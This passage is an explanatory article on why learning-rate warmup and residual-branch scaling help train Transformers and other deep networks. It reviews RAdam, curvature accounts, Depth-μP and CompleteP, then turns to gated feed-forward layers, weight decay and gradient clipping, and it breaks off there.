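Here d is the width of the network, 512 in the base model. With w = 4,000, the learning rate rises to about 0.0007 over the first 4,000 of 100,000 steps, then declines. The paper gives no reason for the formula or the value of w. Later experiments found that warmup could be essential. In *On the Variance of the Adaptive Learning Rate and Beyond* (2019), Liu, Jiang and colleagues removed warmup from a Transformer that translated German into English, and its training loss settled around 10 instead of below 3.

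### The limit on a stable step

If a network has one weight, w, and its loss is ½λw², where λ is the curvature, each training step with learning rate η multiplies w by 1 − ηλ. Training is stable only if η is below 2/λ, so a learning rate that is too high at first can become safe later if the curvature falls.

Suppose the curvature λ is 50 early in training. The limit is then 0.04, and at a rate of 0.1 each step multiplies the weight by −4, taking it from 1 to −4, 16 and −64. If the curvature later drops to 10, the limit rises to 0.2 and a rate of 0.1 is safe. A constant rate would have to stay below 0.04 for the whole run to keep the weight from diverging at the start. With warmup, the rate can stay below 0.04 while the curvature is 50 and reach 0.1 once the curvature has fallen.

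Real networks have many weights, and the direction with the highest curvature limits the learning rate. The example assumes that curvature starts high and falls, and that the learning rate alone determines the size of a step. The second assumption is wrong for Adam, the usual optimizer for Transformers, and researchers looked for an explanation there first.

### Adam's early averages

Adam divides each step by √v, and in the first few steps the running average v depends on very few gradients. Liu, Jiang and colleagues argued that this makes 1/√v unreliable. If gradients follow a bell curve centered on zero, then 1/√v has infinite variance after one step, because a gradient close to zero makes it enormous. They proposed that warmup works by keeping steps small until v has averaged enough gradients.

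"On the Variance of the Adaptive Learning Rate and Beyond" tested whether warmup helps because v, Adam's running average of squared gradients, is unreliable early in training. In one experiment without warmup, Adam spent the first 2,000 steps collecting gradients for v while the weights stayed fixed, and the translation model no longer failed. Another experiment added a larger constant to √v, which keeps 1/√v from becoming huge. This also prevented the failure, but the model ended up much worse than with warmup. These are good tests because they change the supposed cause directly, but any change to v also changes the size of the steps. They therefore can't show whether the original failure happened because v was unreliable or simply because the early steps were too large.

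Liu, Jiang and colleagues then built a correction into the optimizer and called the result RAdam. It multiplies each step by

r = √[ (ρ − 4)(ρ − 2)ρ_max / ((ρ_max − 4)(ρ_max − 2)ρ) ]

where ρ is roughly the number of gradients that v has averaged so far. Its maximum, ρ_max, is 2/(1 − β₂) − 1, where β₂ is the share of the old average that Adam keeps at each step. With β₂ = 0.999, the factor r is about 0.02 when ρ is 5, 0.22 when ρ is 100, and 1 at the maximum. While ρ is 4 or less, RAdam does not divide by √v at all.

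RAdam's factor climbs from near zero to one, and Jerry Ma and Denis Yarats objected that this looks a lot like warmup. According to *Analyzing & Reducing the Need for Learning Rate Warmup in GPT Training* (Kosson, Messmer and Jaggi, 2024), Ma and Yarats found that RAdam amounts to about four steps without Adam's scaling, followed by ordinary Adam with a built-in warmup of around 2/(1 − β₂) steps. They suggested using a linear ramp of that length instead, which is 2,000 steps for β₂ = 0.999. *Ranger21* (2021), which describes an optimizer that combines several such methods, adopted their rule and found that it behaved much like RAdam. RAdam's success is therefore weak evidence that variance was the problem.

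They also questioned the variance explanation itself, and Adam's arithmetic gives some reason to doubt it. On the first step, a tiny gradient makes 1/√v enormous, but it also makes m, the average gradient, tiny, and the two cancel. The first step is therefore never larger than the learning rate, though it is unusual in moving every weight by that full amount at once.

Kosson, Messmer and Jaggi found that RAdam helped a GPT-style language model trained without warmup, but did not match longer warmups. With their β₂, RAdam's built-in warmup lasts only about 40 steps, and even 100 steps of ordinary warmup were too few. They also note that plain stochastic gradient descent and an optimizer called Lion need warmup in various settings, although neither uses v, Adam's running average of squared gradients. Goyal and colleagues also used warmup with stochastic gradient descent. So unreliable averages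 may contribute to the need for warmup in Adam, but they can't be the only cause.

Another explanation is where the Transformer applies layer normalization. The original Transformer adds each block's output to its input and then normalizes the sum. *Why Do We Need Warm-up?* (Alimisis, Islamov and Lucchi, 2025) reports that Xiong and colleagues concluded in 2020 that this placement is the main reason Transformers need warmup. Many later models, including Meta's Llama, normalize the input to each block instead. But *Balancing Early Performance Sacrifices with Long-Term Gains* (Topollai and Choromanska, 2026) found that training Llama-style models still failed in some settings without enough warmup. Image networks with no layer normalization can also need warmup. The placement may affect how much warmup a Transformer needs, but it doesn't explain warmup in general.

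### Large early updates

The same step can change one layer much more than another. A step of length 0.1 perpendicular to a layer's weight vector turns the vector by almost 6 degrees if its length is 1, but by about half a degree if its length is 10. Adam's steps don't shrink when the weights are small, so a small starting weight vector can turn very quickly.

Some evidence suggests the instability comes from particular layers. In *A Closer Look at Deep Learning Heuristics*, Gotmare, Keskar and colleagues (2018) trained image networks with 50 times the usual batch size and learning rate. Freezing the fully connected layers at the end of the network made training as stable as 20 passes of warmup. They left open whether this holds for larger datasets such as ImageNet.

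In 2024, Kosson, Messmer and Jaggi tried limiting the size of the updates directly. According to Alimisis and colleagues, this reduced the need for warmup but did not remove it. Hägele, Hernández-Cano and colleagues, including Kosson and Jaggi, went further in *Improving Neural Network Training by Decoupling the Magnitude and Direction* (2026). They split each weight matrix into a direction of fixed length and a scale that is learned separately, so the learning rate controls how far the weights turn from the very first step.

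With this change, a 181-million-parameter language model trained stably without warmup and reached a lower loss than with it, presumably because it no longer spent its early steps at a needlessly low learning rate. Training also stayed stable when the researchers resumed a 150-million-parameter model from a checkpoint without warmup. These results are strong evidence that oversized relative updates cause much of the early trouble in models like these. There is less evidence for large models. Hägele and colleagues initially kept a short warmup in their larger runs, and they think Adam might still need one in extremely large models because its running averages start out empty.

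### Falling curvature

The other assumption in the one-weight example was that curvature starts high and then falls. Justin Gilmer and colleagues observed in 2022 that the highest curvature decreases during warmup. *Why Warmup the Learning Rate?* (Kalra and Barkeshli, 2024) developed the same idea, that small early steps move a network safely into a flatter region, where larger steps are then possible.

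Kalra and Barkeshli also proposed a version of Adam that starts v at the square of the first gradient instead of at zero. This version doesn't need Adam's usual correction for starting at zero, but keeping the correction multiplies the learning rate by √(1 − β₂ᵗ) at step t. With β₂ = 0.999, that factor is 0.03 at the first step, 0.31 at step 100 and 0.80 at step 1,000, so changing v while keeping the correction produces a warmup. This is one reason it is hard to tell from experiments on Adam alone whether warmup helps because of unreliable averages or high curvature.

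Alimisis and colleagues found that curvature first falls and then rises, which reconciles this account with Cohen and colleagues' finding that curvature typically rises during training until it reaches 2/η. In a language model with 70 million parameters, curvature fell during the first 20 percent or so of the total drop in loss, then started to rise toward that limit. The rise began at the same loss whatever the learning rate or the starting weights.

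All of these runs used a constant learning rate, so curvature can fall without warmup. A rising rate may speed up the fall, but warmup may help partly by delaying large steps until they are safe. Alimisis and colleagues also found that curvature started higher when the initial weights were scaled according to the network's depth, as is common in language models. They suggest this might partly explain why Transformers need warmup.

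### Proofs that warmup can help

In 2025 two groups independently turned the curvature account into theorems. Alimisis and colleagues assume that

curvature ≤ H₀ + H₁ · (L − L*)

where L is the current loss, L* is the lowest possible loss, and H₀ and H₁ are constants. If both constants are 5, for example, the curvature can be as high as 50 when the loss is 9 above its minimum, but only 10 when it is 1 above. The stability limit then rises from 0.04 to 0.2, as in the earlier example, and the safe learning rate goes up as the loss comes down.

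They proved that the assumption holds for several simplified networks, including a Transformer with a single attention layer. They also estimated the curvature of language models with 70 to 410 million parameters and found that early in training, it fell roughly linearly with the loss. This relationship was noisier in image networks.

Under this assumption, a constant rate has to be low enough for the steep start, which makes the rest of training slow. A rate that rises as the loss falls avoids this. But to prove a substantial speedup, Alimisis and colleagues also have to assume either that the downhill direction always points at least partly toward the nearest minimum, or that the gradient stays large while the loss is far from its minimum. For random batches, they add the assumption that a single set of weights minimizes the loss on every example. Without such conditions, they prove only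 a constant-factor improvement.

For practical use they propose multiplying the planned learning rate by

1 / max(1, L/C)

With C = 4, the learning rate is 40 percent of its planned value when the loss is 10, 80 percent when the loss is 5, and 100 percent once the loss falls to 4. In language models and an image Transformer, this schedule did about as well as a tuned linear ramp, and both beat training without warmup. This supports the idea that the rate should follow the loss. The schedule saves little work, though, because someone still has to choose C instead of the length of a ramp.

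*Theoretical Analysis on how Learning Rate Warmup Accelerates Convergence* (Liu, Ge and colleagues, 2025) uses a more general assumption, in which curvature can grow with any power of the remaining loss. It proves that over T steps, warmup can speed up gradient descent by a factor of up to order T. This extreme case requires exact gradients, a bowl-shaped (convex) loss, and curvature that comes almost entirely from the remaining loss. Suppose curvature grows in proportion to the remaining loss, which starts at 10 and has to fall to 0.001. Ignoring constant factors, the guarantee for a constant rate then requires 10/0.001 = 10,000 times as many steps as the guarantee for warmup. With random batches, the largest speedup in the paper is of order √T, again in a special case.

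The paper's own experiment with an image network showed no such large benefit. Over six runs on CIFAR-10, average accuracy was 85.9 percent with the schedule from the theory, 85.8 percent with a linear ramp and 85.6 percent with no warmup. The standard deviation was about 0.2 points, so the differences are barely larger than the variation between runs. The theorems show that warmup can help enormously under certain conditions, but they don't show that real networks meet those conditions. They also don't cover momentum or Adam, which most people use.

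*Where Does Warm-Up Come From?* (Riabinin, Veprikov and colleagues, 2026) extended this approach to optimizers such as Lion and Muon, which limit the size of each step however large the gradient is. If Δ is the remaining loss and K(Δ) is the curvature at that loss, the paper's proof leads to a learning rate of Δ/K(Δ). Suppose K(Δ) = 1 + Δ². As the loss falls, the rate rises from about 0.1 when Δ is 10 to 0.5 when Δ is 1, then drops back to about 0.1 when Δ is 0.1, so the same formula produces both the warmup and the later decay.

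### Warmup with constant curvature

All of these proofs rely on changing curvature. Topollai and Choromanska showed that warmup can help even when the curvature is constant. For example, a loss might have curvature 10 in one direction and 1 in another. Training is stable at a peak rate of 0.19, which is below the limit of 0.2. But in the steep direction, each step multiplies the error by 1 − 1.9 = −0.9, so the weight keeps jumping across the minimum and improves slowly. A single step at a rate of 0.1 would remove that error completely. Warmup passes through such lower rates on its way to the peak, removing error that would shrink only slowly at the peak rate.

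Warmup also slows progress in the shallow direction, where lower rates don't help. In this model, warmup helps in a long training run only when the peak rate is above 2/(1 + 10), or about 0.18. Below that rate, progress is slower in the shallow direction than in the steep one, and a long run does best with no warmup. Above it, progress is slower in the steep direction, and the best warmup length is a fixed fraction of the run.

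Topollai and Choromanska found a similar pattern in language models with 60 to 350 million parameters. At low peak rates, short warmups were best however long training lasted. At high peak rates, the best warmup was longer for longer runs. Sometimes a run with a long warmup was still behind one with a short warmup after both warmups had ended, but overtook it later. Over 128,000 steps, the best runs spent between 23 and 39 percent of training on warmup, far more than they needed just to avoid failure.

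Warmup has at least two separate benefits. It prevents early steps that are too large for the curvature, and it can remove error that would otherwise persist at a high but stable learning rate. Most of the older explanations concern the first benefit and are largely compatible. High initial curvature lowers the largest safe step, while Adam's early averages and small starting weights can make steps too large. This would explain why so many different remedies each reduce the need for warmup. No experiment has yet separated these causes. Hägele and colleagues removed the need for warmup in small models by controlling the relative size of the updates, but they list their method's effect on curvature as an open question.

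### Choosing a warmup length

Topollai and Choromanska found that the shortest warmup that avoids failure gets longer as the peak learning rate and model size increase, and as the batch size decreases. Goyal and colleagues needed warmup for large batches, but they had raised the learning rate along with the batch size.

The length of warmup can also distort other experiments. Engineers often look for the best learning rate on a small model and then use it for a wider one. *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate* (2026) finds that this is unreliable when warmup takes up only 1 to 5 percent of training, because the results are too noisy. The results were much more consistent when warmup took up 10 percent.

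To predict the best length for a long run, Topollai and Choromanska fit a formula to shorter ones:

L = L_∞ + Aτ^(−p) + Kτ^(−q)(W + w₀)^(−s)

Here W is the length of warmup, and τ = T − W/2 is the number of steps, with each warmup step counted as half because the average learning rate during warmup is half the peak. A longer warmup reduces τ, which increases the first power term, but it also shrinks the last factor, which represents the error that warmup removes. The small constant w₀ keeps the formula usable when there is no warmup, and the other symbols are numbers to estimate from the data.

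They tested the formula on a model with 100 million parameters. For each peak learning rate, they used the first 75,000 steps of three runs to choose a warmup length for a run of one million steps.

| Peak rate | Predicted warmup | Loss with prediction | Loss with 1,000 steps | Loss with 10% of the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 1,200 steps | 3.312 | 3.311 | 3.339 |
| 0.002 | 160,000 steps | 3.336 | 3.402 | 3.340 |
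| 0.005 | 392,900 steps | 3.303 | 3.322 | 3.314 |

The predicted warmup length is best or nearly best at every peak learning rate tested, while neither of the two usual rules works well at all of them. The gains over the better rule are modest, and the test covers only small models whose learning rate stays constant after warmup. No one can yet calculate the right warmup length from the architecture and data alone. The numbers in the formula have to come from separate trial runs for each peak rate.

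## Why are residual branches scaled down?

A residual network passes a list of numbers, h, through a series of blocks. Each block computes something from h and adds the result back:

h ← h + αf(h)

The function f is the residual branch, and α is a multiplier. In an image network, a branch usually contains a few layers of weights. In a Transformer, branches alternate between attention, which moves information between tokens, and a small feed-forward network that processes each token separately. He, Zhang and colleagues, who introduced residual networks in 2015, added the branch's output to h, so α was 1. Many later networks use a smaller α. People first found α by trial and error. There are now formulas for it, but researchers disagree about which is right.

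### A cure for networks that died

*Inception-v4, Inception-ResNet and the Impact of Residual Connections on Learning* (Szegedy et al., 2016) added residual branches to Google's Inception network, which made it train much faster. But when a layer had more than 1,000 filters (units that detect a pattern across the whole image), one of the network's last layers began to produce only zeros early in training, after a few tens of thousands of steps. Multiplying the output of each residual branch by a factor between 0.1 and 0.3 prevented this, while lowering the learning rate or adding an extra batch normalization to that layer did not.

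Kaiming He and colleagues had used warmup against a similar problem in very deep networks. In the widest Inception networks, even a warmup learning rate of 0.00001 did not prevent the instability, and the later switch to a high rate could undo the warmup's benefit. Szegedy and colleagues found it much more reliable to scale down the residual branches, which never seemed to reduce the final accuracy, even in networks that didn't need it.

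They did not explain why 0.1 works and 1 does not, or compare different factors. It may have mattered that, to save memory, they had left out batch normalization after each addition, so nothing reset the scale of h as it passed from block to block.

### Small branches in place of normalization

A few years later, researchers trained networks without normalization by making the branches small at the start. *Loop-μP* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) briefly describes two examples, Fixup and ReZero. Fixup reduces the starting weights in each branch according to the network's depth. ReZero removes layer normalization and multiplies each branch by a learned number that starts at zero. SkipInit, which Soham De and Samuel Smith proposed in 2020, also multiplies each branch by a learned number, starting at or near zero.

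De and Smith argued that batch normalization already shrinks the branches relative to h. Suppose each branch normalizes its values, so its output has variance 1 regardless of the input's size. After 99 independent additions to an input of variance 1, h has variance 100 and a typical size of 10. The next branch adds something of typical size 1, a tenth the size of h, even though α was not set to 0.1.

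When every branch starts near zero, even a very deep network begins by passing its input through almost unchanged. This initially prevents the buildup of large values that Bjorck and colleagues found in unnormalized networks. But Yang, Yu and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Tensor Programs VI* that the values can still explode later if the learning rate is wrong, so a rule for deep networks has to cover the learning rate as well as the scale of the branches.

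### How 100 branches add up

Take a network of 100 blocks. The input has variance one, and so does the output of every branch before scaling. If the outputs are independent, they partly cancel and their variances add, so h ends with variance 1 + 100α². If the outputs are perfectly aligned, nothing cancels and their sizes add, so together they have size 100α. (Size here means the standard deviation.)

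| Multiplier α | Final variance of h, independent outputs | Size of the summed outputs, aligned |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 101 | 100 |
| 1/√100 = 0.1 | 2 | 10 |
| 1/100 = 0.01 | 1.01 | 1 |

If each branch's output is about as large as the input, the multiplier for L blocks should be about 1/√L when the outputs are independent and 1/L when they are aligned. For 100 blocks, these are 0.1 and 0.01. With a multiplier of 0.1, independent outputs together contribute as much as the input does, while 0.01 would make them almost irrelevant. If the outputs are aligned, 0.1 makes their sum ten times as large as the input, and 0.01 makes it equal to the input.

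Even slight alignment between block outputs can cause problems in a very deep network. If every pair of outputs has a correlation of 0.1, the summed outputs of 100 blocks have size 3.3 when α is 1/√100. With 10,000 blocks and α = 1/√10,000, the size is 32.

Before training, each block has its own random weights, so the blocks' outputs are nearly independent. During training, all the blocks receive gradients from the same loss, so the changes that one step makes to different blocks tend to push the final result in the same direction and add up like aligned outputs. A good scaling rule has to control both the sum of the initial outputs and the sum of these changes.

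### Depth-μP

A formula is useful in practice because tuning a large network by trial and error is expensive. The maximal update parametrization (μP) adjusts the starting weights and the learning rate to a network's width, so that the best settings for a narrow network also suit a wide one. Yang and colleagues extended μP to depth with Depth-μP, which multiplies each branch by a/√L, where a is a constant that engineers can tune on a shallow network. With Adam, Depth-μP also divides the learning rate by √L.

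For 100 blocks with a = 1, the multiplier is 0.1, so the blocks' outputs, which are independent at the start of training, add up to a size of about one. Each training step changes the weights by an amount proportional to 0.1, and the multiplier scales the effect on h by another 0.1. Each block therefore changes h by about 0.01, and 100 aligned changes add up to about one.

To show that this was the best choice, Yang and colleagues classified all rules in which the multiplier is proportional to 1/Lᵖ and the change in the weights to 1/L^q. The network is stable at the start of training only if p is at least 1/2. During training, the changes in h explode with depth if p + q is below 1 and vanish if it is above 1. So p + q has to equal 1, but this still allows both p = 1/2 and p = 1. They chose p = 1/2 for its feature diversity, because any larger p up to 1 makes neighboring layers in a very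 deep network produce nearly the same output, which wastes some of the depth.

They also predicted that networks would perform better with the absolute value as their nonlinear function, because their theory showed that it makes layers the most diverse among a broad class of such functions. Networks that used it did perform significantly better. With Depth-μP, they trained networks of thousands of blocks, and settings that worked well for shallow networks also worked well for deep ones.

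These results apply to branches with a single layer of weights. Transformer branches have several, and Yang and colleagues found that no rule of this type works fully for them. In a very deep network, preserving diversity forces the layers inside a branch to combine by addition instead of multiplication. Performance suffers, and the best settings shift with depth. They confirmed this in a Transformer trained on web text.

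### CompleteP

Dey, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Don't be lazy*, chose 1/L instead, because it preserves this multiplication. They explain the choice with a network in which h is a single number and each branch has two weights:

h ← h + αw₂w₁h

Suppose a training step changes both weights by δ. The product w₂w₁ then changes by δ(w₁ + w₂) + δ². The first term is what one would get by treating the branch as a linear function of its weights. The second exists only because the two weights multiply each other. With w₁ = w₂ = h = 1, and with the constant part of the learning rate left out, the two terms contribute the following amounts to the change in h:

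| Blocks | Rule | α | δ | Linear term | Product term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1/√L | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.001 |
| 100 | 1/L | 0.01 | 1 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| 10,000 | 1/√L | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.0002 | 0.000001 |
| 10,000 | 1/L | 0.0001 | 1 | 0.0002 | 0.0001 |

Both rules keep the linear term at the same size. But as the network gets deeper, the product term falls from 5 percent of the linear term to 0.5 percent with 1/√L, and stays at 50 percent with 1/L. Researchers call a network lazy if it learns almost as if it were a linear function of its weights. Dey and colleagues argue that the best settings for a shallow network depend on both terms, so those settings are unlikely to suit a deep network in which one term has almost disappeared. Their rule, CompleteP (for complete feature learning), sets the multiplier and also adjusts settings such as the learning rates for biases and normalization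 layers.

Researchers trained Transformers with 2 to 128 layers and looked for the best learning rate and the best size of starting weights at each depth. Both stayed about the same across depths only when the multiplier on the residual branches was proportional to 1/L, where L is the number of layers. The multiplier was 1 in the two-layer network, so it was 1/64 in the 128-layer network.

They also trained language models with about 1.5 billion parameters, not counting the layers that convert tokens to numbers and back. All of them used settings tuned on two-layer networks. The losses on held-out text were:

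| Network | Unscaled branches | 1/√L | 1/L |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 layers | 2.302 | 2.326 | 2.286 |
| 179 layers | 2.386 | 2.417 | 2.330 |

Compared with leaving branches unscaled, scaling them by 1/L saved an estimated 11.8 percent of the computation in the 32-layer network and 34.4 percent in the 179-layer one. Scaling by 1/√L did worse than no scaling. However, the settings came from two-layer networks, so this comparison mostly measures how well settings carry over to greater depth. It does not show how well each rule would do if it were carefully tuned.

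CompleteP also makes deep, narrow networks more practical. In models of this size, a width of only 12 times the number of layers was enough to keep the loss within 1 percent of the best value. With unscaled branches, the width had to be at least 39 times the number of layers. Narrow networks suit hardware with little memory, which can load one layer at a time.

### The number of layers in a branch

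*Spectral Condition for μP under Width-Depth Scaling* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) traces the disagreement between the two theories to the number of layers in each branch. Here |W| is the size of a weight matrix, meaning the largest factor by which it can stretch its input, and |ΔW| is the size of its change in one training step. For the total change in h to be about one, each of the L blocks should contribute about 1/L.

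A branch with one layer has to meet only one condition during training, α|ΔW| ≈ 1/L. A smaller multiplier can go with a larger change in the weights, so any α up to about 1/√L is acceptable. In a branch with two layers, a step can change h through either matrix alone or through both together. Zheng and colleagues require each of these effects to be about 1/L:

α|W₂||ΔW₁| ≈ 1/L

α|ΔW₂||W₁| ≈ 1/L

α|ΔW₂||ΔW₁| ≈ 1/L

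Multiplying the first two conditions and dividing by the third gives α|W₂||W₁| ≈ 1/L. With the usual starting weights, both matrices have size about one, so α must be about 1/L. Branches with three or more layers give the same result.

The third condition is debatable because a network can be stable without it. Scaling by 1/√L also keeps the total change under control. The condition comes from the principle that every kind of weight change should have as large an effect as stability allows. Someone who doesn't accept that principle for the combined effect has no reason here to prefer 1/L to 1/√L.

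Zheng and colleagues tested the rule on language models in the style of GPT-2 with up to 256 layers, using several recent optimizers, including variants of Muon. With 1/L, the best learning rate stayed nearly constant as depth increased, but with 1/√L it shifted. They got the same result after adding a third layer to every branch. This doesn't test the step from one layer to two, where the rule should change according to the theory. The evidence that 1/√L works for single-layer branches comes mainly from Yang and colleagues.

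There were also exceptions. With one Muon variant, the best learning rate seemed fairly stable even without branch scaling. Zheng and colleagues suspected that layer normalization was hiding a problem, so they removed it. Training without scaling then became unstable, while networks with 1/L scaling trained well even at 256 layers. But with the Sophia optimizer, the standard unscaled setup reached a lower loss than 1/L scaling when each used its best learning rate.

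### Networks that reuse their layers

If alignment determines the right multiplier, making the branches more aligned should change it. Looped Transformers can test this. They apply the same stack of L layers N times, so a model with 12 layers and 8 loops runs 96 layers but stores the weights of only 12. Because every loop uses the same weights, the outputs of different loops should be aligned with each other even before training, so the multiplier should include a factor of 1/N.

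Wang and colleagues first checked the alignment in untrained Transformers, comparing up to 64 loops of one 12-layer stack with up to 64 separate stacks. The outputs of the separate stacks were nearly independent, and h grew with the square root of their number. The outputs of the loops were positively correlated, and h grew in proportion to the number of loops. For the loops, a factor of 1/√N still let h grow, but 1/N kept it steady.

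They then trained language models with 12 layers and 1, 2, 4 or 8 loops, trying a range of learning rates for each. With the factor 1/N, the best rate was 0.00125 for every number of loops. Without the factor, the best rate fell to 0.00075 at 8 loops, and training diverged at rates of 0.003 and above with 4 or more loops. They also tried a deliberately small factor, 1/N^1.5. It shrinks the effect of each step by a factor of √N, so the theory predicts that the best rate at 8 loops should be √8 times higher than 0.00125, or about 0.0035. The best rate they found was 0.003.

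This is strong evidence for the mechanism, because the experiment changes the supposed cause and the theory predicts roughly how much the best learning rate should move. The experiment doesn't show how aligned the branches of an ordinary network become, but Wang and colleagues also measured that. In an ordinary 48-layer model after training, the outputs of different layers had little in common unless the layers were close together. In trained looped models, the outputs of different loops were still positively correlated, except for those of the last loop.

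The same paper also provides evidence against a strict 1/L rule for ordinary depth. Its full multiplier is proportional to 1/(N√L), so it keeps 1/√L for layers with separate weights, even though the branches of a Transformer have several layers. With the learning rate also scaled by 1/√L, the same base rate was best for stacks of 12, 24 and 48 layers. This is only a fourfold range of depth, much narrower than the range in which Dey and colleagues saw 1/√L fail. But Wang and colleagues also cite two papers, one by Hägele and colleagues, in which the best learning rate carried over with both multipliers. In two settings, 1/√L reached a slightly lower loss.

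### Results with the Scion optimizer

The most direct challenge to all these rules comes from Filatov, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Scaling Needs Optimal Norm*. They used Scion, an optimizer that fixes the size of each layer's update however large the gradient is. They trained small language models with 2, 16 and 64 layers and compared three ways of combining a branch with its input:

- add the branch's output unscaled;
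- multiply the output by 1/(2L), as in CompleteP, counting two branches per layer;
- multiply the output by 1/(2L) and also shrink the input slightly, so that the two factors add up to one.

The learning rates tested were a factor of two apart, and the best one was in every case 0.25 or a rate next to it. Scaling the branches also made the loss slightly worse. With ordinary starting weights, the best loss at 64 layers was 3.62 without scaling and 3.67 with the CompleteP multiplier.

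Filatov and colleagues suspect that their network design is partly responsible. They normalize the input to every layer of weights, whereas most Transformers normalize only the input to each branch. This normalization, together with an optimizer that fixes the size of the updates, may already have much of the effect of a multiplier. When they removed the normalization at the start of each branch, training often diverged.

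The comparison did not include a multiplier of 1/√L, and each run lasted only 2,048 steps. The multiplier was 1/4 in the two-layer network, where Dey and colleagues would have used 1. Even at that depth, scaling raised the best loss from 4.10 to 4.13. So part of the difference at 64 layers probably comes from the constant in front of 1/L, not from how the multiplier changes with depth.

A year later, Pot, Lefebvre and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Rate Transfer and Feature Learning Across Depth for Constrained Spectral Optimizers*, tested Scion again and got a different result for the loss. They proved, under assumptions they checked by experiment, that any multiplier from 1/√L to 1/L keeps training stable if the learning rate changes with it. In GPT-style language models, the best base learning rate carried over across depths with both 1/√L and 1/L. In the deepest model, the best-performing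 learning rates differed in loss by less than 0.04 percent. The match was looser in an image network without attention.

In the language models, a multiplier of 1/L gave the best loss overall, ahead of both 1/√L and no scaling, though this comparison used only one random seed. In a small network with two layers per branch, trained 50 times on handwritten digits, 1/√L made learning lazier as depth increased, at the rate Dey and colleagues had predicted. Without scaling, learning was not lazy, but training diverged in deep networks.

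Pot and colleagues therefore treat complete feature learning as a possible reason for better results, but not as a requirement for carrying over the learning rate. This separates two claims that CompleteP had combined. Their finding that scaling branches by 1/L gives a lower loss still conflicts with the October 2025 ablation, in which unscaled branches did best with the same optimizer. Pot and colleagues describe the earlier study as using 1/L, but its main experiments left the branches unscaled.

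### From a trick to a formula

In 2016, the only way to choose α was to try a few values. Now an engineer can tune a shallow network and calculate the multiplier for a deep one, along with the matching change in the learning rate. Engineers still have to find the best warmup length through trial runs. The theory also predicts what happens when the multiplier is wrong, and the experiments with looped networks matched one of these predictions fairly closely.

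The formulas only give how the multiplier should change with depth. The constant in front still has to be tuned, and the Scion results suggest that it can affect the loss. The formulas also don't fully explain the original trick. Factors of 0.1 to 0.3 happen to match 1/√L for networks with about 11 to 100 blocks, but the Inception networks failed in training when their layers became too wide, not when the networks became too deep.

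Researchers still disagree about whether to scale branches by 1/√L or 1/L. Some favor 1/√L because it keeps layers diverse, while others favor 1/L because it keeps the layers within each branch working together. They chose these goals because they expected them to improve learning, and neither goal follows from stability alone. At the depths people commonly use, normalization and newer optimizers may also make the choice less important. Settling the question would require tuning each rule separately at every depth, with the same optimizer and normalization, and comparing one-layer branches with two-layer branches.

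## How common are unexplained methods in deep learning?

Batch normalization, warmup and residual scaling all spread before anyone had tested why they work. These three could be unusual, since researchers write more about famous puzzles than about ordinary settings. One way to check is to look at the other parts of a typical current recipe. In *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained language models at Tencent with a recipe close to that of Meta's Llama 2. Besides warmup, their recipe includes gated feed-forward layers, weight decay and gradient clipping. Dropout was once just as standard, and an optimizer called Muon has recently replaced Adam in some of the largest models.

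### Gated feed-forward layers

The feed-forward network in a Transformer takes the list of numbers x for one token, multiplies it by a weight matrix, replaces negative results with zero (a function called ReLU) and multiplies by a second matrix:

max(0, xW₁)W₂

In 2020 Noam Shazeer at Google tried computing two lists from x and multiplying them together, entry by entry. The version in Llama, called SwiGLU, is

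(Swish(xW) ⊗ xV)W₂

where ⊗ is the entry-by-entry product and Swish(z) = z/(1 + e^(−z)) is a smooth relative of ReLU. The first list acts as a gate. Where it is near zero, almost nothing gets through, whatever the second list contains. To make up for the third matrix, Shazeer narrowed the layer from 3,072 units to 2,048, which keeps the number of weights the same.

Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, reports these losses on held-out text:

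| Nonlinear function | Without a gate | With a gate |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 1.677 | 1.645 |
| GELU | 1.679 | 1.633 |
| Swish | 1.683 | 1.636 |
| None | not tested | 1.648 |

The gate lowered the loss with all three functions, and the choice of function made little difference. Even a gate with no nonlinear function beat every ungated layer. In shorter runs, repeats of the same design differed by about 0.005, so the gain is probably real. These results don't show why the multiplication helps, and Shazeer did not guess, writing "we attribute their success, as all else, to divine benevolence".

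Six years later the question is still open, and the evidence is less clear. In Zhao and colleagues' 1.2-billion-parameter models, an ungated layer that squares the output of ReLU averaged 48.8 percent across 12 benchmarks, while SwiGLU averaged 48.3 percent with the same number of weights. The difference is too small to prove that the ungated layer is better, but the results give no sign that models of this size need the gate.

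### Weight decay

Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly at each step. In AdamW, the usual version of Adam for language models, the update is

w ← w − η · m/√v − ηλw

With a learning rate η of 0.001 and λ = 0.1, the last term removes 0.01 percent of the weight per step. If the gradient stayed at zero, the weight would fall to 37 percent of its starting value in 10,000 steps.

Unlike the other methods here, weight decay came with a good theory. Researchers began using it in neural networks in the late 1980s, reasoning that large weights let a network's output change sharply to fit noise in its data. In 1991 Anders Krogh and John Hertz proved that it can improve a linear network's results on new examples.

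People now use weight decay where this theory doesn't apply. Shrinking the weights cannot make the function simpler if a normalization layer follows, because that layer cancels the change in scale. Large language models also see most of their training text only once or a few times, which leaves less room for overfitting. Yet in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) call some weight decay essential for training these models.

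Weight decay probably helps by stopping the weight vectors from growing so long that each training step barely changes their direction. In 2018 Guodong Zhang and colleagues found evidence for this effect in networks with batch normalization. If length is what matters, holding it constant should work at least as well. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (2026) tests this in language models with 1.2 billion parameters. Muon with ordinary weight decay used training text about 10 percent more efficiently than AdamW, and Muon with weight matrices of fixed norm (overall length) used it 20 to 30 percent more efficiently than AdamW.

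For years, many people also misunderstood what their weight decay code did. They added λw to the gradient, which works as intended in plain gradient descent, but Adam then divides the result by √v. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that weights whose gradients vary little then decay more strongly than the rest. If √v is 0.01 for one weight and 1 for another, the first decays a hundred times as fast. AdamW fixes this by applying the decay separately.

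### Gradient clipping

Gradient clipping limits the length of the gradient. If the length ‖g‖ is above a threshold c, the program replaces g with

g · c/‖g‖

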